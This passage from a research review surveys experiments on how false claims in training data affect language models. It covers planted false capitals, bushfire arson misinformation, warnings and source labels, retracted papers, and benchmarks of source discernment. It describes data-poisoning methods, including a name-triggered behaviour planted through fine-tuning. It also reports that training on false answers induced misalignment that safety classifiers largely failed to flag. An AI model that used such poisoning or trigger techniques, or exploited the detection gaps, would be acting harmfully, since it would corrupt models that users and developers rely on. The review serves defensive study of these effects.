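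The control matters because any narrow training can damage a model. In a separate test, training on false capitals lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score on the exam benchmark MMLU by 4.4 points, but matched truthful training lowered it by about 4.1, so most of the damage came from the extra training rather than the falsehoods.

The researchers first tested the models directly by comparing how probable each model rated the true and false capitals as endings for sentences about a country's capital. Then they used the models in a guessing game. Each board has the true capital, the false one and six other cities. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is among a given four of the eight cities. A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the answers, so the pick can change only if the answers do.

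| Model | Direct tests favouring the false capital | Game picks the false capital (truthful → false training) | Game picks the true capital (truthful → false training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
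| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The models favoured the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests, but false picks in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The game's design explains part of this gap, because four of the seven questions separate the true capital from the false one, and usually at least three of those answers must be wrong for the false capital to win. But the gap also appeared in answers to single questions. On those that separated the two capitals, the smallest poisoned model favoured the false side only 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for truthfully trained models.

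Most of these models had therefore learned to complete a sentence with the wrong city without fully internalising the claim. Slocum and colleagues' planted facts did spread into distant tasks, but they trained on varied documents, whereas Tian and Rizoiu used short statements built from templates. When Slocum and colleagues replaced their varied documents with paraphrases of a single text, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse at applying the false fact elsewhere. Variety in the training texts seems to lead a model to believe a claim rather than just repeat its wording, and a popular myth appears on the web in many different contexts.

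A model that favoured the true capital when asked directly could still choose the false one on a board. With 500 statements per country, the two smallest models each favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. Those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smallest model's choice moved from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of 18 for the next size up. For the smallest model, the true capital in these cases had gone from being roughly 100 million times as probable per token as the false one to only about 1.2 times. A test that records only which answer is more probable would miss this change.

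False training also caused mistakes that look unrelated to the planted claim. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but choices of the planted false answer rose by only 10.3 points. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the rule may lead to a third city.

### Repair by truthful retraining

Further training without the false statements didn't remove their effect. In one experiment, after 2,048 more training steps on text that left out the affected countries, the number of answers beginning with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

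Training on the correct statements restored the direct answers. In an experiment where false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models favoured the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons. But they picked the true capital in only 10.8% of games, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing. Models that received the same corrective training but had never seen the false statements picked it in 88.4% of games.

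The corrected models could name the capital again, and they picked the false one on only 25 of 825 boards. But their answers to yes-or-no questions about it had become nearly random. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and to 49.0% of the others.

This result comes from three runs with one model. Llama and Gemma also lost accuracy in the game after truthful correction, but so did their unpoisoned controls, so the falsehoods can't have caused all of the loss. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu placed false statements beside the true ones instead of replacing them. After correction, the poisoned models were 82.7% accurate, and the remaining differences from the controls went in both directions. The web usually contains both the true and false versions of a claim, so this milder result is probably the better guide to the effect of ordinary misinformation.

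### The Australian bushfires

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts blamed Australia's bushfires on arsonists and said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 of them. The police had in fact reported legal action against 183 people, only 24 of whom were charged with deliberately lighting fires.

The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from these posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. They then asked each copy for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, with twelve prompts and three training runs per condition.

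Models trained on the false posts wrote in 15 of 36 answers that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 false answers came from the ten prompts, out of twelve, that didn't mention arson. Seven of the 15 contained the number 183 and others gave figures such as 133, 18 or 13, so a search for "183" would have missed more than half of them.

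To find out which part of the posts taught the story, the researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately.

| Wording in the training passages | Number in the passages | Answers that mention arrests for arson |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests for arson | 183 | 66.7% |
| Arrests for arson | 24 | 58.3% |
| Charges over alleged deliberately lit fires | 183 | 0% |
| Charges over alleged deliberately lit fires | 24 | 0% |

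The wording determined whether models repeated the story, almost regardless of the number. One model had the correct figure of 24 but described those people as arrested for arson. Each row has only 12 answers, so the difference between the first two rows means little, but the difference between the two wordings appeared in all three training runs.

As training on the original posts continued, the models gave the posts' exact number less often but still usually gave a large one. When the researchers asked how many people faced charges for deliberately lighting fires, answers of exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48. The researchers then used each answer to decide whether the count exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100, both of which were false. Wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Models trained on neutral text made 68 wrong decisions, often because they guessed 133, so the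 posts caused only some of the errors. Models trained on the corrected posts made 48 wrong decisions.

### Whether clean data dilutes the harm

The experiments suggest that how well clean text weakens the effect of false text depends on its content as well as its amount. When Churina and colleagues diluted false passages with true passages about the same facts, false answers became much rarer. Slocum and colleagues diluted theirs with an equal number of unrelated web pages, which did nothing to contradict the false passages, and the model still adopted most of the false claims.

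Clean data can sometimes strengthen the effect of planted material. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and received a 19th-century name no longer in use. Afterwards, the model answered only 8.1% of Michael's general questions as a 19th-century person would. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which users with other names received modern bird names, the figure for Michael rose to 71.9%, while other users rarely got such answers.

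Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the original 600 examples, the name Michael always appears together with a question about birds, so nothing shows which of the two calls for old-fashioned answers. The language model mostly attributes them to the bird questions, and its general conversation hardly changes. The added examples show that bird questions alone don't call for old-fashioned answers, which leaves the name as the explanation.

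The effect depends on a trigger. In a similar experiment, where a hidden signal in lists of numbers taught models to answer in German, removing the names eliminated the effect. The effect was weaker or absent when the clean data was general instructions instead of closely matching examples. The experiments used small models, mostly with light fine-tuning, and tested styles and behaviours instead of factual beliefs.

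Most false claims on the web have no deliberate trigger, so this result is no reason to expect clean pages to strengthen them. But some conspiracy sites may share a vocabulary that acts as a trigger. Clean pages on the same subject could then teach a model to repeat the false claim only when a question uses that vocabulary, and a test with neutral questions would miss it. The result also shows a weakness in filters that judge each document separately, because the same document can be nearly harmless in one corpus and harmful in another.

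### Artificial doses and the web

The studies differ so much in design that no single number can serve as a safe dose.

| Study | Models | When the material was added | Dose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gevers and Daelemans | BERT | Continual pretraining | Up to 10,000 false texts | No loss on a fact-checking task |
| Alber and colleagues | Medical language models | Pretraining | 0.001% of training data | Greater risk of medical harm |
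| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion parameters | Pretraining, followed by post-training | 0.1% of tokens, shared by 100 comparisons | Lasting preference for planted answers |
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | Pretraining | 250 documents | Gibberish after a trigger; beliefs not tested |
| Churina and colleagues | 0.5 to 7 billion | Continual pretraining | 10% to 100% of passages | 5% to about 64% false answers |
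| Slocum and colleagues | Mainly 70 billion | After post-training | 40,000 documents per fact | Firm belief, except in implausible claims |
| Tian and Rizoiu, capitals | 0.5 to 48 billion | Continual pretraining | 1,000 statements per country | Nearly all direct tests false; 1.7 to 14.4 points more false picks |
| Tian and Rizoiu, bushfires | Qwen3.5 | Continual pretraining | 100 passages, 1.76% of tokens | Arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers |

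Even a tiny percentage of a training corpus can be a lot of text. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 0.001% would be about 59 million tokens, three times as much as Slocum and colleagues used to plant a single fact. Zhang and colleagues' 0.1% was 100 million tokens, or about a million per comparison if they divided it evenly. Few false claims are likely to be repeated across that much text by accident, though an organised campaign might produce enough.

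The experiments also mostly lack material that contradicts the correct answer. In the textbook subjects for which Mohri and colleagues counted web pages, less than 8% of the relevant pages contradicted it. That is below the lowest dose of falsehoods that Churina and colleagues tested, and false answers were already uncommon at that dose.

Timing probably also makes the laboratory results look worse than they would in ordinary training. Most of these studies added the falsehoods to a model that had already finished pretraining and tested it soon afterwards. In a real corpus, false pages are scattered among trillions of other tokens, and post-training comes later. Zhang and colleagues did add the falsehoods during pretraining and then post-train the models, but their training runs were only about 5% as long as the full run they were imitating.

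For some claims, however, a false share close to 100% is realistic. A fabricated report about a recent event may go uncontradicted for days or weeks, and a model trained on pages from that period would have no older knowledge that conflicts with it. Slocum and colleagues' most plausible category of planted claims was invented events from after the model's original training data ended. They searched the internal activity of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, for a simple signal that separated planted falsehoods from true statements. The signal identified most of the other planted claims but missed all the invented events.

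## Experiments on warnings and source labels in training data

In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, every document about a planted claim supported it, so distinguishing good sources from bad ones gave the model no advantage. Other researchers have added labels to training data that show which sources are right, or attached explicit warnings to false documents. These experiments test whether a model uses signs of unreliability during training, not only when someone asks it to review a page.

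### Random tags for reliable and unreliable sources

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave early evidence that a model can learn which sources in its training data to trust. They used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with random aliases such as "xyz", and wrote definitions that linked an alias to a name, such as Cleopatra. Every definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings, so the model couldn't know from pretraining what they meant.

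The training had two stages. In the first, the model saw tagged definitions of aliases, along with questions and answers about the same aliases. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers. If one linked xyz to Cleopatra, a separate example gave xyz's occupation as queen. Definitions with the second tag never did, so one might link abc to Socrates while the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom. The tags therefore indicated whether a source was reliable, but the model could learn this only by combining separate documents.

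In the second stage, the model was trained only on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. No training example asked about these aliases, so relying on one definition more than another couldn't reduce the penalty. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. They call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

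The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 runs. The model learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so it had memorised the unreliable ones too, but it used them less when answering related questions. A model that resisted misinformation during training would have to treat false statements in much the same way.

The effect grew as the tags became more accurate. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied on them so heavily that it internalised false definitions tagged reliable more than true ones tagged unreliable. A model that learned this way from the web might resist errors in forum posts but be more likely to absorb errors from a newspaper, such as a travel feature that calls Sydney the capital of Australia.

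The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, because a model can't detect that a definition is wrong unless it has learned the relevant facts, for example that Socrates didn't live in the UK. A much smaller network, trained from scratch on a number game that needs no outside knowledge, showed a weak version of the effect. The effect may therefore grow with size because larger models have learned more facts, rather than because they are better at distinguishing reliable sources from unreliable ones.

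One result doesn't fit. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on aliases whose definitions had a third tag, which it had never seen before the second stage, than on those with the reliable tag. The model may have mainly learned to discount definitions with the unreliable tag. That would explain why it did well with an unknown tag, but not why it did better than with the reliable one, and the researchers had no explanation either. When they merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the third.

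The main effect has a partial explanation. Each training example moves the model's parameters in some direction. After training on the first stage's data, definitions with the reliable tag moved the parameters in a direction more similar to that of correct answers about the same alias, even for aliases the model hadn't seen yet. Learning such a definition would therefore also improve the answers. It remained unclear why training makes these directions more similar.

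*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) later described the effect as a kind of inference, in which the model finds the source reliability that best explains its training data. Truth-discovery methods are designed to do something similar when they weight sources. But the 2024 experiments used toy data with perfectly visible tags, and later evidence from more realistic documents is less encouraging.

### Labels that mark useful text

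Labelling useful text can also help a model memorise the facts in it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a network can store by training it on invented biographies. They then made seven eighths of the training text junk. When each useful fact appeared 100 times in training, the junk cut how much useful knowledge the network stored by up to a factor of 20. Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two. When each useful fact appeared 300 times, a network trained with junk and the token stored as much as one trained without junk in which each fact appeared 100 times.

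The training included no explanation of what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare adding the token to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that models can learn on their own which websites are rich in knowledge.

However, the junk consisted of biographies of 100 million other invented people, not false claims. Most of these people appeared in training at most once, so memorising them was wasted effort. When the junk covered only 1,000 people and repeated them constantly, it did not harm the useful knowledge. The token therefore marked facts that were repeated, as popular myths are. A website that named Sydney as Australia's capital on thousands of pages would count as a useful source by this standard.

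### Website names in realistic pretraining

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on real web pages. They put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of training, then left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. The table shows results for models with 1.6 billion parameters.

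| Training | TruthfulQA | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 160 billion tokens | 35.2 | 55.7 |
| 160 billion tokens, stricter quality filter | 37.8 | 56.0 |
| 240 billion tokens | 37.8 | 56.7 |
| 160 billion tokens with domain names | 38.5 | 56.7 |

Adding domain names reduced the training data needed by a third. The model trained with them also scored highest on TruthfulQA, but this is weak evidence that they made it more truthful. Each score comes from a single training run, and a test of 817 questions has a margin of error of about three points. Training on more text alone raised the score almost as much.

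When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random string, the average score stayed at 56.7, so the model benefited from knowing which pages came from the same site, not from the names themselves. They suggest that it may have learned to prioritise useful sources, but allow that it may only have organised its knowledge better, without learning which sources were good.

The labels could also affect the finished model's answers. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 54.7% without a label, 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia website, and 53.6% when it began with the address of the forum 4chan. The model's parameters were the same each time, so the label affected which knowledge it used.

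A developer could label pages with quality scores instead. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond URLs*, using the educational scores from FineWeb-Edu. Scores rounded to whole numbers made no noticeable difference. Scores given to a tenth of a point let a model reach the same benchmark results with 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, about the same reduction as full web addresses gave. None of their nine benchmarks targeted misconceptions.

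Training with source labels can also make a model worse at recognising the source of unlabelled text. For *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained networks on artificial languages, some with labels on half of the texts showing which grammar had produced them. Given the first five symbols of an unlabelled text, a network trained without labels continued it grammatically 81% of the time, while one trained with the most detailed labels never did. Given 25 symbols, both did so more than 80% of the time.

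Higuchi and colleagues found that the labelled network hadn't learned to infer the grammar from so few clues. This is a drawback for a chatbot, since users ask short questions and don't say what kind of source they want the answer to resemble. Gao and colleagues ended training with an unlabelled phase, which may reduce the problem. Without that phase, their model's average score on ordinary prompts fell to 50.3.

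### Truthfulness as a trait of certain authors

Most training text has no reliability label, but its style and content give clues about who wrote it. Joshi, Rando and colleagues propose in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) that models group authors into personas. A public health agency and a national newspaper cover different subjects, but they share a formal style and agree on many facts. A model might represent them as one kind of author and conspiracy websites as another, and then write like whichever kind the context suggests.

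Before Alpaca, an early chat model, began answering a TruthfulQA question, a simple classifier could predict from the model's internal activity whether the answer would be true. Its predictions were better than chance but far from reliable. Something in the wording of a question apparently leads the model to write like one kind of author.

They then trained Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions. On the remaining questions, which concerned unrelated facts, its share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic grader, and from 32% to 58% according to human graders. Training on ordinary trivia didn't help. Training on false answers lowered the share of truthful answers to 10%, according to the automatic grader.

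Part of the gain may be superficial, because the correct answer to a question about a myth often begins with "No". On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%, so a general shift towards falsehood did carry over to new questions.

An experiment with arithmetic shows when such a shift is possible. Joshi and colleagues invented authors who wrote equations with unfamiliar symbols. Each symbol had two possible meanings, and the researchers chose one as true. In one version of the data, some authors nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. When a new author used the true meanings of three symbols, the network trained on this data correctly predicted that the author would also use the true meaning of a fourth.

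In the other version, each established author was right about some symbols and wrong about others. The network predicted that the same truthful newcomer would be wrong about the fourth symbol, because the most similar established author was wrong about it. A model can therefore learn truthfulness as a general trait only if authors who are right about one subject tend to be right about others. This is plausible for encyclopedias, but less so for a physicist who also writes about nutrition.

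The researchers could also recover both the true and the false answer from the network's activity, whichever kind of author it was imitating. If large models work the same way, post-training only has to make them choose the answer a reliable author would give, not teach them the truth about each myth. That would explain how a small amount of post-training can correct so many misconceptions.

But post-training can only select from what the model has already learned. If reputable sources also call Sydney the capital of Australia, the reliable persona will repeat the error. Telling sources apart was also easier in the arithmetic experiment than it is on the web, because a token at the start of each equation identified its author.

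### Documents that say they are false

Slocum and colleagues added a plain warning to their planted documents, saying that the text was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The model easily recognised these documents as untrustworthy when asked about them, but training on them still implanted the claims. The warning weakened belief only in the most implausible claims. An instruction to pretend that the information was true did prevent the model from coming to believe it.

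Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in detail in *Negation Neglect*. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a Python programming textbook. They generated documents that presented each claim as fact, then added several sentences before and after the text to warn that the story was fabricated and that nobody should believe it.

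Their main model was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model with 397 billion parameters. They trained a separate copy on each claim and asked it 50 questions, some of which checked that it wasn't just repeating the documents. Before training, the model treated the claims as true in 2.5% of its answers. After training on the documents with warnings, it did so in 88.6%. When the researchers put the same documents in the prompt instead, the figure was 15.3%, so the model could understand the warnings when it read them.

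The wording made a large difference.

| Training documents | Answers that treat the claim as true |
|---|---|
| No warning | 92.4% |
| Warnings before and after the text | 88.6% |
| Warnings that also give the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Denial within the sentence, as in "did not win" | 0% and 7% (two claims) |

Repeating the warning around every sentence that mentioned the claim barely helped. The 7% came from a claim that an invented man was a dentist. The model denied this in conversation but still tended to write "dentist" when a question left a blank after his name.

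The same thing happened in the other models tested, Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen model. Other kinds of label also failed. Training on documents that labelled a claim as fiction, or as having a 3% chance of being true, raised the smaller Qwen model's belief rate from 12% to more than 97%.

The way training penalises prediction errors probably explains part of this. In a document with warnings, most of the words still present the story as fact, and training makes those words more likely. The story's words are the same with or without the warning, so attending to the warning helps little in predicting them. A denial such as "did not win" is different because it is part of the story text that the model learns to produce.

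But the penalty doesn't force the model to believe the claim. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model on the documents together with conversations in which it denied the claim. This model predicted new documents of the same kind just as well as one that believed the claim. When they removed the conversations and continued training, the belief quickly came back. Training evidently favours the solution in which the model believes the claim, but the paper doesn't establish why.

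*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes fine-tuning a model on false claims that fact-checkers have paired with corrections, so that it learns to reject each claim and write the correction. The proposal keeps this material strictly separate from ordinary training text. According to the paper, the protection would probably be narrow, so examples about health wouldn't guard against political falsehoods.

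### Whether warnings fail in ordinary pretraining

Mayne and colleagues fine-tuned finished models on one claim at a time, so their results may not apply to pretraining. Models are pretrained on a great deal of fiction without learning that Harry Potter is a real person. But many pages discuss him as a character in a book, whereas no document in the main experiment contradicted the Sheeran story in its own sentences.

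Contradicting a claim in the training data seems to reduce a model's belief in it. In an informal trial, belief in the more absurd claims fell to nearly zero when documents asserting a claim were mixed with an equal number that put the denial in the same sentence as the claim. Famous myths have many debunking articles that would supply such denials, but a hoax that survives on the web only as a copy with "this story is false" at the top may have none.

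Pretraining might also teach a model what warnings mean, if heeding them helped it predict enough of the other text in the corpus. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' random tags worked because other examples confirmed them. Mayne and colleagues tried this with warnings on a small scale and got mixed or negative results. They conclude that if models do learn during pretraining to discount unreliable sources, the ability is either weaker than one might expect or doesn't extend to cases like theirs. A proper test would scatter labelled falsehoods through a full pretraining run.

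### Training a model to state what it doesn't believe

A model that resists a false claim may still be harmed if its developer keeps training it to repeat the claim. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on answers that were wrong but harmless in themselves, to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness, from small slips to nonsense, and trained control models on correct answers to the same kinds of question.

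The researchers then asked the models unrelated questions designed to reveal misalignment, meaning harmful or deceitful attitudes that the developer didn't intend. In the mathematics experiment, 4% of answers were misaligned after training on the mildest errors and more than 60% after training on the worst. The models mostly kept their general abilities. They gave wrong answers when they wrote freely, but still assigned more probability to the right ones in multiple-choice questions.

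Worse answers differ from milder ones in many ways, so this alone doesn't show that disbelief caused the problem. A second experiment changed only one fact at a time. The researchers chose 12 recent events whose true outcome the model strongly preferred, and generated three sets of training answers for each. One set gave the true outcome, and models trained on it showed no rise in misalignment. The other two gave the same false outcome, but the model generating one set was told to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false, while the model generating the other was given a detailed description of a world in which it was true.

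Both false sets taught the model to state the wrong outcome. The set based on a coherent world made the model believe the falsehood more deeply, as measured by a classifier applied to its internal activity. It also caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Across the facts, the models that still represented the truth most strongly were the most misaligned. Disbelief is a reasonable explanation for the difference in misalignment, but differences in wording between the two sets may also have contributed.

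A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any false dataset, and a GPT-4o judge at most 1.2%, although both flagged at least 76% of openly harmful medical or financial advice. A third method, which looked for undesirable traits in the model's internal response to the data, detected that the answers were false but couldn't identify which of the two false sets would do more damage.

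Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used question-and-answer training, in which the model learns to give the false answers itself. They didn't test training on documents, so the results don't show that misinformation on web pages makes a pretrained model misaligned. The results are more relevant to updating a finished model. A model with older knowledge can treat a correct update about a surprising event as false, and a developer who checks only whether the model repeats the new fact won't notice this.

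### Retracted papers

Labels seem to change what a model learns when other training text makes them useful, or when the sentence stating a false claim also denies it. They tend to fail when they accompany a false account that nothing else contradicts. Retracted scientific papers are a common real example of such an account, because journals usually leave the text unchanged and add a notice.

Training data often lacks any notice that a paper was retracted. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of academic papers made for training language models, and estimates that it contains about 12,200 of them. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Not all of these papers are wrong, since journals also retract work for plagiarism or duplicate publication. The retraction notices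 cite errors or unreliable results in 27% of cases.

Trained models often fail to identify retracted articles. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. The models classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. When a model did identify a retraction, the reasons it gave were often wrong.

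A model trained on a retraction notice may not apply it. In rough early trials, Mayne and colleagues found cases in which a model correctly identified a paper as retracted when asked about the paper, but repeated its findings when asked about the subject. The model could also have learned those findings from unmarked copies and news reports, so these cases don't prove that it failed to apply the notice. Matching the corpus against a list of retractions and removing the unreliable papers before training is safer for developers, because it doesn't depend on the model applying a label.

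## Tests of how finished models judge claims and sources

Developers can look up retracted papers because journals announce retractions, but nobody keeps a list of most false claims. To find those claims in a corpus, developers need a tool that can judge unfamiliar claims and sources, and a finished language model is the obvious candidate. A chatbot with web search has to make the same kind of judgment whenever two pages disagree.

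Researchers usually test how well a model judges claims and sources by putting claims into a prompt and recording how its answers change. These tests are only indirect evidence about training, since Slocum and colleagues' models could recognise untrustworthy documents and still learned from them. The tests are a better guide to how well a model would filter its successor's training data or assess pages it has just retrieved.

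### How far a claim moves a model's answer

The largest such test is Learn2Discern, a benchmark that Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) used to run about 670,000 trials with 13 models in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. In each trial, the model first answers a numerical question. The prompt then attributes a figure to a news outlet, and the model answers again. The figure is the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three, so about a fifth of the claims are true. The outlets are 132 real news sites that vary in reliability and popularity, and their reliability scores combine several established rating systems.

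The benchmark scores two kinds of discernment. Source discernment means changing one's answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. The paper measures it as the rank correlation between the size of the change and the outlet's reliability score. Truth discernment means changing one's answer more for claims that bring it closer to the truth than for claims that do not. Its measure is the rank correlation between the size of the change and the improvement on offer, which is

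|P − T| − |C − T|

where P is the model's first answer, T the true answer and C the claim. Both correlations run from −1 to 1, and zero means no relationship.

One question is about the ratio of pupils to teachers in Angola in 1984. Suppose there were 40 pupils per teacher and the model first answers 30. It is then told that a respected newspaper gives the figure as 80. Adopting that figure would raise the model's error from 10 to 40, which counts as an improvement of −30. If the model moves to 60, it has changed its answer by 30 and doubled its error. In another trial, the model is told that the newspaper gives the correct figure of 40. Adopting it would be an improvement of 10, but the model moves only to 35. This model has poor truth discernment, because it moved six times as far for the misleading claim. If it also moves to 60 when the figure of 80 is attributed to a disreputable site,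 it has no source discernment either.

The table covers seven of the 13 models. The last column shows how often a model kept a correct first answer when given a false claim.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Kept a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.026 | −0.043 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.029 | 0.16 | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
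| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.032 | 0.13 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |

No model scored above 0.06 for source discernment. The questions use very different units, which could hide a real effect, so a second measure compared only trials with the same question and multiplier. In those comparisons, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable outlet only 51% to 52% of the time. Popularity influenced the models about twice as much as reliability did, but both correlations were tiny (0.07 and 0.03). Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn to treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness.

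Truth discernment was generally better in larger and newer models, while source discernment was not. The researchers suggest that a model that reasons better can check a claim against its existing knowledge, whereas judging a source takes specific knowledge about that outlet. There were exceptions, such as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had better truth discernment than the 14-billion-parameter version.

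Models with truth scores slightly above zero are resisting some of the worst claims. A model that accepted every claim would move its answer from 30 to 80 when given the false figure and from 30 to 40 when given the true one. Because it would move furthest for the most extreme claims, it would score well below zero if its first answers were reasonably accurate.

Even so, new information helped the models little overall. Their first answer was wrong in 63.5% of trials. They then moved towards the truth in 21.3% of all trials, moved away from it in 22.1% and did not move in the rest. They would do better on mostly accurate web pages, but they handled claims best on the subjects where their first answers were already most accurate and they needed help least.

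### Misjudging a source and ignoring the judgement

A model may have low source discernment because it lacks information about which outlets are reliable, or because it fails to use that information. To distinguish these cases, the researchers told the models to rate each source's reliability before answering again. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the expert scores, so the models had moderately good information about which outlets to trust.

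With this prompt, source discernment rose to 0.089. When the researchers replaced the expert scores with the models' own ratings, it was 0.46. Much of the failure therefore comes from misjudging outlets, but the models also only partly applied their own judgements. The 0.46 may be too high, because if a model reads the claim before it rates the source, an implausible figure in the claim could lower both the rating and the change in its answer.

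Asking a model to check its first answer before changing it made it keep correct answers more often, and step-by-step reasoning improved two of the measures related to truth. Telling models to weight old and new evidence by its reliability improved source discernment, but it also made them change their answers too readily, which lowered truth discernment.

A user could misquote a newspaper, so the researchers told two models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, that a web search had verified the quotation. The results were similar.

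Models respond more clearly to differences between broad kinds of source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables about invented people, companies and events. The two tables came from different invented sources and disagreed on one detail. Eleven of the models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. This is compatible with the scores on Learn2Discern, which compares only news sites, because a model can prefer newspapers to forum posts without being able to distinguish reliable newspapers from unreliable ones.

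Repetition easily overturned this preference. When Schuster and colleagues showed the social media user's table twice, every model switched to that user's version, although the second copy added no evidence. The repetition shifted the models' probabilities by an average of 30 points. Naming two users above a single copy shifted them by only 6 points, so repeating the text mattered far more than adding a second user. Telling the models to disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. Fine-tuning one small model and prompting it about credibility cut the effect of repetition by almost 80%.

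### Instructions to ignore a bad source

A user or developer could tell the model to disregard unreliable material. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, tried this with documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. GPT-4o wrote the documents in the styles of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and unsigned conspiracy texts. Ahdritz and Kleiman put the documents in the prompt, each with a web address, and instructed the model being tested to discard untrustworthy sources.

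The test has three tasks. In the first, only a bad source contains the answer, and the model should say that it doesn't know. In the second, a good source and a bad one contradict each other. In the third, the model writes a summary and should leave out claims that appear only in the bad source. The table gives error rates with fan fiction as the bad source and, in the second and third tasks, *Britannica* as the good one.

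| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer from fan fiction | 99.8% | 71.3% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Choose *Britannica* over fan fiction | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Keep fan fiction out of a summary | 29.5% | 6.7% | 33.5% | 48.7% |

The three models on the right reason at length before they answer, and they were much better at choosing between sources. This helped less when the bad source was the only one that gave an answer. OpenAI's o3 almost never chose fan fiction over *Britannica*, but when no other source gave a figure, it repeated the one from fan fiction nearly every time.

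All the models could identify the better sources when asked directly. In one case, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing and needs corroboration. It then mentioned in its summary a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that existed only in the story.

The first task may exaggerate the problem. The agency in the question is invented, so a model could reasonably give the only figure anyone has written about it, although this breaks the instruction. Errors on the second task are harder to excuse. In that task, GPT-4o's error rate rose from an average of 20.3% on the synthetic documents to 28.8% on real news articles, and Gemini's rose from 9.3% to 24.0%. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the reliable and unreliable news articles were harder to tell apart because their styles were similar. If so, the models' apparent media literacy is partly an ability to recognise style,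 which quality classifiers also measure.

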